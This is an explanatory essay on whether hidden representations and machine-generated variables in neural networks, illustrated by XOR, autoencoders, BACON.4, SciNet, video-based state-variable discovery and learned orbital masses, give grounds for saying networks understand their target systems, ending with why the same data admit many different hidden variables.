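# Hidden representations and machine-generated variables in neural networks as grounds for attributing understanding

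## Hidden representations and the argument from them to understanding

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of simple arithmetical steps. Its designers choose the kinds of steps and how many there are, but a training procedure uses examples to find the numbers that control them. Such networks now translate text, forecast the weather and predict the shapes of proteins. The large ones compute enormous numbers of intermediate values that nobody specified.

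Some of these intermediate values correspond to things in the world. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the example of protein language models, networks that take in the amino acid sequences of proteins and whose internal states come to carry information about the proteins' structure and function. Scientists arrive at unobserved quantities, such as fields and genes, in a way that looks at least a little similar, by starting from measurements and positing something that underlies them. Philosophers of science have therefore begun to ask whether a network's internal states ever have theoretical content, the kind that a scientific theory's posits have, and whether such content could justify the claim that the network understands its target system. The target system is whatever the network makes predictions about, which may be a part of the world or a formal domain such as arithmetic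 or a board game.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

Neural networks are made of units. As Jurafsky and Martin (2024) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and one further number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function. The output is the unit's activation. One very common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

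The usual example of why hidden layers matter is "exclusive or" (XOR), a function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the simplest kind cannot compute it, because such a unit can only sort inputs by which side of a straight line they fall on. The four possible input pairs form the corners of a square. The two that need the output 1 sit at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the other two.

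Two hidden units solve the problem. The solution that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce is:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Hidden layer (h₁, h₂) | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The middle column shows the hidden representations. A hidden representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces in an intermediate layer, so the hidden representation of (1, 1) is (2, 1). The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same hidden representation because both hidden units respond only to the sum of the inputs. h₁ counts how many inputs are on, and h₂ is above zero only when both are. In this new form, a straight line can separate the cases, which makes the output unit's task easy. However, the hidden layer no longer carries any information about which of the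 two inputs was on, so no later layer could recover it.

### Where the weights come from

Somebody picked the nine numbers in this example by hand (six weights and three biases, two of which are zero), but in practice training finds them. Training starts from small random values, runs an example through the network, and measures how far the output is from the correct answer. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output to work out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error. Training moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with more examples.

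Suppose that the weight from h₂ to the output is −1.5 instead of −2. On the input (1, 1), the output is then 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The correct output is 0, so the squared error is 0.25. The derivative of the error with respect to this weight is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. A step of size 0.1 moves the weight to −1.6, which on its own would reduce the output to 0.4 and the error to 0.16. The same method works for weights in earlier layers. For the weight from x₁ to h₂, the derivative is the error signal at the output (2 × 0.5 = 1) times the weight from h₂ to the output (−1.5) times the input (1), or −1.5, so training raises that weight from 1 to 1.15.

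This calculation never needed a correct value for h₂. The training data give the correct value only for y, and whatever the hidden units end up computing is a by-product of getting y right. In this way, a network can come to contain a machine-generated variable, a quantity that it computes internally but that was not among its inputs or training labels.

Engineers normally hold some examples back as test data, because a network can do well on its training data by memorizing individual cases without picking up any regularity of the target system. XOR has only four possible inputs, too few to show whether a network has memorized the cases or learned the regularity. A lookup table with four rows would do as well, which is one reason nobody is tempted to credit this network with understanding.

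### Hidden map, readout and latent space

It helps to cut the network in two. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, writes the whole function as a hidden map followed by a readout:

f(x) = g(r(x))

The hidden map r takes an input to its hidden representation, and the readout g turns that into the output. For XOR, r is the pair of equations for h₁ and h₂, and g is the equation for y. The latent space is the space of possible hidden representations at a given layer, with one dimension per unit. In the XOR network it is two-dimensional, and the four inputs occupy three points in it. A network with many layers can be split at any hidden layer, and each split has its own r, g and latent space, so a claim about what "the" hidden representation contains is incomplete unless it specifies the layer.

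The latent space is interesting because of how it is organized. Freeborn points out that very different inputs can land close together there if the network treats them alike for its task. The merging of (0, 1) and (1, 0) is an extreme case.

The word "representation" causes confusion because engineers and philosophers use it differently. When Jurafsky and Martin describe the hidden layer as a representation of the input, they mean that it is the input in a new numerical form. Philosophers usually also require a representation to be about something, so that it can be correct or mistaken. The pair (2, 1) is a hidden representation in the engineers' sense. Suppose an electrician connects x₁ and x₂ to the two switches that control a hallway lamp, which is lit when exactly one switch is up. The arithmetic is unchanged, but it is now at least arguable that h₁ is about the number of switches that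 are up, and that a faulty sensor would make it wrong. Freeborn uses the term "bridge principles" for the fixed links that make this difference, such as sensors, encodings and decoding rules.

### Autoencoders and the bottleneck

Many experiments on machine-generated variables use autoencoders. The XOR network learns from labelled examples, but MIT's lecture notes *Autoencoders* start with inputs that have no labels, where it is not obvious what there is to learn. An autoencoder solves this problem by using the input as its own label. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Learning*, describe an encoder that maps the input to an internal code and a decoder that maps the code to a reconstruction of the input. In the notation above, the encoder is r, the decoder is g, and training pushes g(r(x)) towards x.

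If the code had as many numbers as the input, the network could copy the input. Designers therefore often make the code smaller, and the narrow layer that holds it is called the bottleneck. The network can then reconstruct the input only if the data contain some regularity that lets a few numbers represent many.

If the second number in every data point is twice the first, as in (1, 2), (3, 6) and (5, 10), a single code number is enough to reconstruct each point exactly. The encoder sets h = x₁, and the decoder returns (h, 2h). The decoder's weights store the doubling rule, so a point that breaks it, such as (3, 3), comes back as (3, 6).

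The code appeals to philosophers because it is a quantity that nobody named, and everything in the reconstruction that depends on the particular input has to pass through it. But an encoder that set h = 5x₁, with a decoder that divided by five, would have worked equally well, which makes it harder to defend reading the code as *the* quantity behind the data.

### Whose understanding

Writing about AI and understanding tends to conflate three questions. The first is whether people understand the network. Kästner and Crook (2024) address this in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, arguing that the divide-and-conquer methods common in explainable AI fail to show how a trained system works as a whole. The second is whether people can use the network to understand the world. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart (2025) sets out the worry that a model can give scientists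 understanding of its target only if they understand the model, and discusses Emily Sullivan's reply that a model can do this without being simple or transparent. The third is whether the network itself understands anything about its target system.

A yes to any one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Anyone who has followed the table above understands the XOR network completely, but that does not show that the network understands hallway lamps. A biologist could learn a great deal about proteins from a network that understands nothing, just as astronomers learn about stars from telescopes. The argument from hidden representations concerns the network's own understanding. Human understanding of networks still matters as a source of evidence, because without some view of the inside, the only evidence would be behaviour.

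### The argument in six premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows, with the sceptic's denial after each premise.

1. Networks form variables that nobody gave them. *The sceptic sees only a function fitted to data, with intermediate sums that do not deserve the name of variables.*
2. Networks use these variables to produce their outputs. *The sceptic replies that researchers can read the information off the hidden layer, but that the output may not depend on it.*
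3. These internal states are about the target system. *The sceptic grants a correlation and holds that any aboutness comes from the people who interpret it.*
4. Some of this content is theoretical: it goes beyond the observed quantities and ties many observations together. *The sceptic finds only the inputs again, summarized or re-encoded.*
5. The theoretical content is accurate enough. *The sceptic points out that false or accidental patterns can also yield good predictions.*
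6. Having and using accurate theoretical content is enough for some kind of understanding. *The sceptic thinks that understanding takes something more, such as the ability to explain, or consciousness.*

The conclusion is that some networks understand something about their target systems, so the first five premises need to hold only for some networks and some of their states. This makes each premise easier to defend, but the same state must satisfy all five. If one experiment shows that a game-playing network uses a certain state, and another finds a state in a different network that accurately represents a physical quantity but that the network does not use, the two results together are not an instance of the argument.

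The complaint that networks merely fit curves has a solid basis. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, grants that from one vantage point networks are nothing but parametrized functions that an algorithm fits to data, before asking what might be special about them. The XOR network's output, for example, rises linearly from 0 to 1 and then falls linearly back to 0 as the sum of its inputs goes from 0 to 2. Every ReLU network is built from flat pieces like these, and Freeborn accepts that such networks are, taken literally, sophisticated curve fitters. He denies that this settles anything about understanding, because a function made of flat pieces can still track a real structure in its target. That seems right, because the description is true of every ReLU network, good or bad, and so cannot by itself distinguish those that understand from those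 that don't.

Premise 3, on aboutness, divides the literature more sharply. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) holds that people need to be able to attribute content to AI systems and are currently badly placed to do so. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation*, argues that generic networks, built with few theoretical constraints, fall short of what scientific representation requires, though he thinks constraints drawn from theory can supply some of what is missing. Rowbottom and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI's successes*, make a weaker claim that does not establish premise 3. They argue that predictive success supports the existence of quasi-representations, states that would count as representations if they were also about something.

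*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) instead tries to establish correspondence with the world in one step. It argues that networks play the role of a theory, and that their success on new data would be a miracle if their internal states did not correspond at least roughly to entities in the world. This would help establish accuracy as well as aboutness. But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* lists several ordinary reasons a network might predict well, including spurious correlations and hidden data leakage, where information about the answers gets into the training data. A high test score therefore needs a lot of checking before it counts in favour of premise 5.

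No experiment on a network could establish premise 6 by itself, because the premise depends on what understanding is. Machines might also understand even if the argument fails. Freeborn's own account of understanding requires an internal model that tracks some property of the target without memorizing it, and that the system can use for prediction through stable bridge principles. The model's content does not have to be theoretical, so on this account a network could fail to satisfy premise 4 and still understand something.

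## Variables that a learning system generates for itself

The premise that networks form variables nobody gave them is the easiest part of the argument to test. Researchers can pick a target system they know well, leave one of its quantities out of the data, and look for that quantity inside the trained system. They have done this since about 1980, at first with programs that were not neural networks.

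Suppose a program learns to predict the braking distances of cars from speed, tyre age, air temperature and paint colour by training on thousands of measured stops. After training, one hidden unit takes a low value when the tyres are old and the air is freezing, and the predicted distance grows as this value falls. The value is a machine-generated variable because it differs from stop to stop and nobody measured it or told the program to compute it. An engineer might well name it "grip". Three other quantities in the example are not machine-generated variables. The measured distance is a label, which people supply as the correct answer. Speed is a selected input feature, because the program learned to rely heavily on it and ignore paint colour, but it was already in the data. The number by which the program multiplies the square of the speed is a fitted parameter, which training found but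 which is the same for every stop.

Almost every trained network generates variables in this sense, so the premise alone does little to distinguish one network from another. It becomes interesting when a variable matches a quantity that scientists had to invent. Even then, how much credit the network deserves depends on how much of the answer its designers built in.

Whether a number counts as a variable or a fitted parameter also depends on which cases one compares. If the braking program kept a separate number for each car, that number would be the same for all of a car's stops but differ between cars, and it would start to look like a property of the car, such as its weight. Some of the best-known results in this field involve numbers of this kind.

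### BACON.4 and intrinsic properties

BACON was a series of programs that searched for numerical laws in data. *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) describes a version called BACON.4. Its users told it which quantities it could vary (the pressure, temperature and amount of a gas, say) and which one it could request measurements of (the volume). If two quantities rose together, the program computed their ratio, and if one rose while the other fell, it computed their product. It treated a constant result as a law. It added any other result to its data table as a new column and applied the same rules to it.

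A stone falls 5 metres in one second, 20 metres in two and 45 metres in three. Distance divided by time gives 5, 10 and 15, which still rise with time. The program therefore divides by time again, gets 5 in every case, and has found Galileo's law of falling bodies.

A column of ratios is new, but anyone with the original columns can compute it. BACON.4 went further when a result depended on a name, such as that of a substance. *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* (Bradshaw, Langley and Simon, 1983) illustrates this with the law for the temperature of mixtures that the chemist Joseph Black found around 1760. In the simplified version below, with round numbers, an experimenter stirs one kilogram of a hot substance into one kilogram of water at 0 °C.

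| Hot substance | Starting temperature (°C) | Final temperature (°C) | Final ÷ starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 30 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Water | 60 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Oil | 30 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Oil | 60 | 20 | 0.33 |
| Sand | 30 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Sand | 60 | 12 | 0.2 |

The ratio is constant for each substance but differs between substances, and a name such as "oil" can't be used in an equation, so BACON.4 assigned a number to each name. Langley and Zytkow call such numbers intrinsic properties. Their example is mass, where object A might get the value 1.43 and object B the value 2.61. In the mixing experiment, a single equation works if water is given the value 1, oil 0.5 and sand 0.25. Each value is r/(1 − r), where r is the ratio in the last column. Black called this property specific heat.

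These numbers do more than relabel the rows, because the program could reuse them elsewhere. Suppose the experimenter stirs sand at 60 °C into an equal mass of oil at 0 °C, a mixture that is not in the table. The specific heats act as weights in an average, so the final temperature should be (0.25 × 60 + 0.5 × 0) / (0.25 + 0.5) = 20 °C. Bradshaw and colleagues describe the corresponding step in their own example, where the specific heats inferred earlier fit the new data when the second substance changes too.

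Chemists had the relevant measurements for decades before Black made sense of them, partly because many assumed that only the amounts mattered and not the kind of substance. BACON.4 had a head start because its designers had already chosen temperature, mass and kind of substance as the variables, and had written the rule for assigning numbers to names. The program itself found that Black's law needed a number for each substance, and calculated those numbers.

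### SciNet and the choice of question

Neural networks let researchers do without some of BACON's ready-made columns. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) introduced SciNet, a network whose encoder compresses a set of observations into a few latent neurons, the units of the bottleneck. SciNet's decoder receives a question, also written as numbers, and has to output the answer rather than reconstruct the observations, so the latent neurons need to hold only what the question requires.

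One test used a simulated damped pendulum, whose swings gradually die away. The observations were 50 positions from the first five seconds, the question was a time up to ten seconds, and the answer was the position at that time. The simulation varied the spring constant κ, which mostly sets how fast the pendulum swings, and the damping factor b. It kept everything else fixed, including the mass (1 kg) and the starting position (1 m). The correct answer was then:

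x(t) = e^(−bt/2) cos(ωt), where ω = √(κ − b²/4)

SciNet had three latent neurons. After training, the activity of one depended almost linearly on b and hardly at all on κ, another depended almost linearly on κ alone, and the third barely changed. The typical prediction error was below 2% of the starting amplitude. Neither κ nor b was among the inputs or the answers, so both count as machine-generated.

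Both the training method and the data favored storing κ and b in separate neurons. SciNet's training minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty, which grows as the distribution of each latent neuron's activity moves away from a standard bell curve. The penalty discourages neurons from carrying information, which explains why the third one stayed idle, and it pushes them to vary independently of each other. The simulation also drew κ and b independently. If stiff springs had usually come with heavy damping, the training would have done less to separate the two, and Iten and colleagues say that correlated cases need further criteria. They also stress that what makes a representation good is "a choice we have to make" and not a property of the physical system.

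The variable a network generates also depends on the question it has to answer. In another simulation, a free particle hits a particle that is circling on the end of a rod. SciNet received data on both particles before the collision. The question gave several positions of the free particle afterwards, and the network had to predict where the particle on the rod would be. Total angular momentum is conserved in the collision, so this one number, together with the information in the question, is enough to make the prediction. SciNet had a single latent neuron, and its activity tracked the total angular momentum. If the task had been to give the full path of both particles before the collision, one number would not have been enough, and the neuron would have had to store something else.

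SciNet can also show how many variables a system needs even when nobody can interpret them. It takes two real numbers to specify the state of a qubit, the simplest quantum system, and six for a pair of qubits, if the state is "pure" (has no classical uncertainty). Iten and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of latent neurons to predict measurement results. The error fell as they added neurons, up to two for one qubit and six for a pair. When they restricted the measurements so that the data could not determine the state, the error stayed high however many neurons they added.

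SciNet's most famous result concerns the planets. The team simulated 3,665 weekly observations of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, covering the lifetime of Copernicus, with Earth and Mars on circular orbits. This version of SciNet encoded the two starting angles into two latent neurons and then had to predict the angles for the following weeks. The designers allowed it only one way to move forward in time, which was to add the same constant to each neuron every week:

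r(next week) = r(this week) + constant

After training, the two neurons held weighted sums of the angles of Earth and Mars *as seen from the Sun*. The predictions were accurate to within 0.4% of a full circle.

The restriction helps because angles measured from the Sun change in constant steps on circular orbits, by about 6.9° a week for Earth and 3.7° for Mars. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes slows down, stops and moves backwards, so no constant step can reproduce its path. The Sun's angle seen from Earth already changes in constant steps, because it is Earth's angle seen from the Sun plus 180°. SciNet still had to find an angle for Mars that does the same. It found one without any data from the Sun's point of view, which is a real achievement. But people imposed the requirement of constant steps, and it excludes almost every alternative. Iten and colleagues write that SciNet uses heliocentric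 angles when "forced" to find variables that change in a very simple way, and they note that some systems may have no such variables.

*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) loosens this restriction. A neural ordinary differential equation, which is a network that outputs rates of change, learns how the latent numbers evolve. The designers assumed that some differential equation governs the motion but did not restrict its form. For motion under gravity, the latent numbers turned out to be weighted sums of the distance r and the velocity dr/dt. The learned rates of change were weighted sums of the velocity and the acceleration, which is consistent with differentiating the latent numbers.

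### Counting the variables in a video

SciNet's inputs were positions, angles and probabilities, which people had already chosen to record. In *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) started from raw video to try to find a system's state variables, the smallest set of numbers that specifies its state at a given moment. A single pendulum has two, its angle and its angular velocity. A double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the first, has four.

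Their method has three stages. In the first, an autoencoder predicts the next frames of a video from a pair of consecutive ones. It needs a pair because a single frame shows where the pendulum is but not how fast it is moving. Each frame has 128 × 128 pixels in three colours, so a pair contains 98,304 numbers. The autoencoder's bottleneck holds far fewer numbers, but still more than the physics requires.

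The next step is to estimate how many of the bottleneck's dimensions the data use. Each moment of video corresponds to a point in the latent space. If the points lie along a curve, doubling the search radius around one of them roughly doubles the number of neighbours found. On a surface the number roughly quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of roughly 2^d. Algorithms based on this kind of reasoning estimate the points' intrinsic dimension, which need not be a whole number. Finally, a second autoencoder compresses each latent point to a matching number of variables, which the team call neural state variables.

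In the table, the estimates for systems with a known answer come from the appendix to *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, and those for the other three come from a press release by Columbia Engineering (2022).

| System | Source of the video | Known number of variables | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle moving around a circular path | Simulation | 2 | 2.19 |
| Spiral wave in a chemical reaction | Simulation | 2 | 2.16 |
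| Single pendulum | Simulation | 2 | 2.05 |
| Rigid double pendulum | Laboratory | 4 | 4.71 |
| Swing stick (a desk toy with two swinging sticks) | Laboratory | 4 | 4.89 |
| Elastic double pendulum | Simulation | 6 | 5.34 |
| Air dancer (a figure that a fan blows about) | Laboratory | None | 8 |
| Lava lamp | YouTube | None | 8 |
| Flames | YouTube | None | 24 |

The estimates are impressively close for a method that starts from pixels. When rounded, they are right for the three simplest systems and off by one for the other three. The estimate for the double pendulum was 4.7, which rounds to five, but the team went on to study a set of four variables. Hod Lipson, whose laboratory did most of the work, said the team thought 4.7 was "close enough".

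The estimates also depend on the choice of algorithm. Those in the table for the known systems come from the Levina–Bickel algorithm. Chen and colleagues also tried four others, whose estimates for the circling circle ranged from 2.66 to 6.33. They judged Levina–Bickel the most robust across the six known systems. That is a sensible reason to use it, but the judgment depends on knowing the right answers, and nobody has an independent count for flames. The figure of 24 might be about right, or it might be off by much more than one, since the estimates for the two largest known systems after the double pendulum show errors in both directions.

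According to Columbia Engineering, the team could not identify all four of the double pendulum's variables. Two loosely corresponded to the angles of the arms, but the other two did not match well with velocities, energies or various combinations of known quantities. The team was still confident that the set was valid because it gave good predictions. Each time the program was restarted, it produced the same number of variables but different ones.

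The appendix gives another reason to take the small set of variables seriously. When a network predicts a video step by step and feeds each prediction back in as the next input, small errors can build up until the images no longer show a possible state of the pendulum. A wide bottleneck has spare dimensions in which these errors can build up. Passing the prediction through exactly as many variables as the system needs removes those dimensions. Chen and colleagues therefore alternated several steps through the wide bottleneck, for accuracy, with one through the neural state variables, to return the prediction to a possible state. For the rigid double pendulum, this gave reasonable long-term predictions whether they used three, four, five or six wide-bottleneck steps in between.

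### Variables that scientists can calculate with

Neural state variables are awkward to work with. A pendulum swings smoothly, but the values of its neural state variables can jump from one moment to the next, and calculus needs quantities that change gradually. Huang, Cho and Chen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, therefore added a penalty on large jumps between consecutive moments. On its own this penalty has a cheap solution: shrink every trajectory into a tiny region where no jump can be large. The team added another constraint that pushes the trajectories to spread out and fill the space. A further network then learns how fast the variables V change at every point:

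dV/dt = F(V)

The method found two variables for a mass on a spring, two for a single pendulum, four for a real double pendulum and three for the flow of a fluid past a cylinder. The number for the fluid flow matches earlier mathematical work. Without such a small set of variables, describing the flow would require the velocity at every point in space.

These smooth variables allow the kind of analysis physicists do with equations. A system is in equilibrium when nothing changes, so Huang and colleagues solved F(V) = 0 for the single pendulum and decoded the stable solution back into an image, which showed the pendulum hanging straight down. The method works even if the training videos don't contain that state. They also estimated how fast the oscillators swing near equilibrium, and distinguished chaotic from regular motion by starting the double pendulum from two nearly identical states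 and watching the trajectories separate. They present such results as starting points that still need verification. The smoothness they imposed is a mild assumption for a pendulum but would suit a bouncing ball less well, since the ball's velocity reverses almost instantly.

Udrescu and Tegmark (2020), in *Symbolic Pregression*, had earlier aimed for variables simple enough to write equations in. They used symbolic regression to find the equations, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits the data. The program must be given the quantities that the formula should relate, and they call the step that finds these quantities "pregression".

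Udrescu and Tegmark simulated videos of a rocket moving in front of a fixed background. An encoder turned each frame into a point in latent space, and an evolution network predicted each point from the two before it. For a rocket in steady motion, the next position is simply twice the current one minus the previous one, so 2 and 4 lead to 6. An encoder that stored the cubes of the positions (8, 64, 216) would preserve just as much information, but the rule connecting them would be much more complicated. Complicated solutions vastly outnumber simple ones, so training tends to find them by default. Udrescu and Tegmark call this the Alexander principle, after a child of one of them who liked to comply with requests in the most complicated way the instructions allowed.

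They had to close several loopholes of this kind. They penalised non-linear rules to favour simpler solutions. The network then learned to make its prediction errors tiny by shrinking the whole latent space, so they measured errors relative to how far the point had moved. A two-dimensional latent space also tended to get stuck with folds in it. According to a theorem from knot theory, a surface cannot be knotted in five dimensions, so they trained with five and afterwards kept the two directions that accounted for most of the variation. With these changes, the method recovered the rocket's x and y coordinates even from videos they had badly warped, and symbolic regression could then find the equations of motion.

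This result is nontrivial because the warped images contain no straight grid from which to read off x and y. But the rocket's coordinates emerged because the designers preferred simple laws of motion and kept adjusting the training until the network produced variables that followed such laws.

### Learned masses and a learned force

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used real observational data from a NASA database, which gave the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at 30-minute intervals. They used 30 years of data for training and the following three years for validation. The network had to predict each body's acceleration from its displacements from all the others.

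The network's structure copied classical mechanics. The same small neural network took the displacement between each of the 465 pairs of bodies and computed a vector that plays the role of a force. The designers made the force on one body exactly opposite to the force on the other, which is Newton's third law. The program then added the forces on each body and divided the total by a number specific to that body. This number plays the role of mass, since acceleration is force divided by mass under Newton's second law. Training adjusted the force network and the masses together, with the Sun's mass fixed at 1.

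The learned masses differed from the true ones by 9.1% on average. The estimates were poor for Venus and Mercury, which have no moons to pull on, and for small moons such as Phoebe and Nereid. This pattern makes physical sense because a body's mass affects only how other bodies move. The gravitational force on a body is proportional to its own mass, so its mass cancels out of its own acceleration.

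The team then used symbolic regression on the force network. They sampled 500 cases, recorded the force that the network computed, and let a program build formulas from the displacements and learned masses using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The program scored more than a hundred million candidates by how much accuracy they gained for their added complexity. The best one had the form of Newton's law:

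**F** = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

Here **r** is the displacement between the bodies and r is its length, so the strength of the force falls with the square of the distance. When the team replaced the force network with this formula and refitted the masses, the average error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from. The network's orbits started to drift after several months, while the formula with the refitted masses did as well as Newtonian gravity with the correct masses.

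The network, however, contained a force function that worked for distances and masses like those in its training data, not the formula itself. A separate program found the formula, a short expression that approximated the function. The learned force and masses are the relevant result for the argument about what networks contain, and the formula is good evidence of what force the network learned.

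The masses also resemble BACON.4's intrinsic properties, since each is a number attached to a named object. BACON.4 introduced such a number only when its rules detected the need for one. Lemos and colleagues included a parameter for each body in advance, along with the equation that makes it a mass. The values are fitted parameters with respect to time, because each body keeps the same number, but they vary from body to body as a physical property would.

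### Sorting the supplied from the generated

| Work | What people supplied | What the system found |
|---|---|---|
| BACON.4, in Bradshaw and colleagues | Measured quantities, names of substances, rules for forming ratios and products and for attaching numbers to names | That a law needed a number for each substance, and its values |
| SciNet's pendulum, in Iten and colleagues | At most three variables, a pressure to keep them independent, the question | That two were enough, and that they matched κ and b |
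| SciNet's planets, in Iten and colleagues | Two variables that change by constant steps | Combinations of heliocentric angles |
| Chen and colleagues | Pairs of video frames, a method for estimating dimension | An approximate number of variables, and one set that predicts well |
| Huang and colleagues | The same, plus smoothness and spreading out | Variables that allow the calculation of equilibria and frequencies |
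| Udrescu and Tegmark | A preference for simple laws, five dimensions cut to two | The rocket's coordinates |
| Lemos and colleagues | Newton's second and third laws, forces between pairs, one number per body, random rotations of the data, convenient coordinates | The masses, and a force that fits Newton's law of gravitation |

The middle column is never empty, and it probably never could be. Lemos and colleagues say that nobody can discover a theory without imposing some constraints or assumptions, so it is a poor objection to these results that people supplied something. It is more useful to look at what else the system could have found. SciNet could have used its third neuron. The learned force in the solar system could have fallen with the cube of the distance, or failed to depend on the masses in any simple way. In each case the designers left the answer open, and it was determined by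 the data.

Freeborn describes an orbit network whose designers left it much less to work out for itself. He imagines an inventor bringing a mechanical neural network to the court of Emperor Rudolf II, where Kepler worked on the orbit of Mars, and he built two modern versions of it. Both train on a small set of Tycho Brahe's observations, including twelve made when Mars was opposite the Sun in the sky, and predict where Mars will appear on a given date.

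The baseline version fits one curve to Mars's longitude over time and another to its latitude. It reproduces the observations and captures some real regularities, including the loops in which Mars seems to travel backwards. But it gives no value for the orbit's eccentricity, which measures how far an ellipse departs from a circle.

The Keplerian version arrives at an eccentricity of about 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, close to the modern values of 0.093 and about 687 days. Freeborn had built in the assumption that Mars moves around the Sun on an ellipse, with its speed changing according to Kepler's rule, so the network had to find only the numbers that specify one such orbit. The eccentricity is therefore a fitted value for a parameter that a person had already labelled "eccentricity". The data determined that value, which could have been zero, meaning a circle, but the network could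 not have found an egg-shaped orbit.

Freeborn raises the worry about credit himself and replies that Kepler did not search through all possible curves either, but worked within a limited range of geometrical ideas. This is a fair point about science in general, but Kepler had to give up combinations of circles and settle on the ellipse, whereas the network started with the ellipse. Freeborn suggests that a more general system might choose the type of curve from a wider range of models. If such a system settled on an ellipse, it would have a much better claim to have found the shape of the orbit as well as its measurements.

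## Why the same data allow many different hidden variables

Each time the Columbia team restarted its program, the program found different variables for the double pendulum. This could happen even with a perfect program and unlimited video, because a network can predict the same data equally well using different sets of hidden variables.

Suppose a network computes latent variables z, and a readout g turns them into the output, so y = g(z). Let h be any invertible function. A second network could store w = h(z) instead, with a readout that undoes h before applying g:

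g(h⁻¹(w)) = g(h⁻¹(h(z))) = g(z)

The two networks give the same output for every input, so no test of their predictions can distinguish them. With a single hidden variable, the ambiguity is limited. For example, the autoencoder that stored five times its input had only changed the unit. With two or more variables, h can also mix them, so it is unclear whether either network has found "the" quantities behind the data.

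### Rotating two independent variables

An obvious way to narrow the choice is to require the hidden variables to be statistically independent, so that the value of one gives no information about the other. Suppose a program draws pictures of a ball from two numbers, z₁ for its size and z₂ for its brightness. It picks each number independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

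u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The new variables u and v each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of z₂ and z₁, which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so u and v, like z₁ and z₂, are independent standard normal variables. A plot of the pairs is a round cloud of points, which looks the same after rotation.

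An autoencoder that stored u and v would reconstruct the pictures just as well, since its decoder could recover z₁ as (u − v)/√2 and z₂ as (u + v)/√2. u and v would also pass any test of independence. But making the ball bigger would change both u and v, and neither would be size or brightness.

The trick depends on the cloud being round. If z₁ and z₂ were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the points would fill a square, and a 45-degree turn would make it a diamond. At the diamond's right-hand tip, u is as large as possible and v must be zero, so the two are no longer independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this dependence to try to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as two voices from the recordings of two microphones. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) explains that ICA can recover the sources,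 up to their order and scale, if the mixing is linear and at most one source is normally distributed.

This solution no longer works when the mixing can be non-linear. Stretching some parts of a variable's scale and squeezing others can give any continuous variable a normal distribution. A mixing function can therefore make both variables normal, rotate them and then reverse the stretching and squeezing. The results are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, like the originals, but each depends on both originals. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) lists rotations of this kind as one of two classic counterexamples.

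The other construction starts from the observed data. Given the heights and weights of a large group of people, one can replace each height with its percentile, and each weight with its percentile *among people of the same height*. The second number is evenly spread at every height, so it is independent of the first. Starting with weight instead gives a different independent pair. Georges Darmois published such a construction in 1952, according to *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023). In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) call it absurd that, as a consequence, any observed variable could count as one of the hidden sources if independence were the only criterion. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed more generally, in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent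 component analysis*, that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions, which differ in more than order and scale.

### The same rotation for a pendulum

A pendulum's angle θ and angular velocity ω are not independent sources, since each determines how the other changes. One might hope that this extra structure would fix the variables. For small swings, with time measured in suitable units, the equations of motion are:

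dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = −θ

Rotate the pair as before, so that u = (θ + ω)/√2 and v = (ω − θ)/√2. Then:

du/dt = v and dv/dt = −u

These are the same equations. The variable u is the angle that the pendulum will have an eighth of a full swing later, and v is its angular velocity at that moment. A preference for simple laws, which helped Udrescu and Tegmark recover their rocket's coordinates, gives no reason to choose one pair over the other. People would still choose θ because a single photograph shows it, but that reason concerns the link between the variable and the picture. Simplicity does help with larger swings, where the restoring force depends on sin θ and the equations for u and v become messier than the originals.

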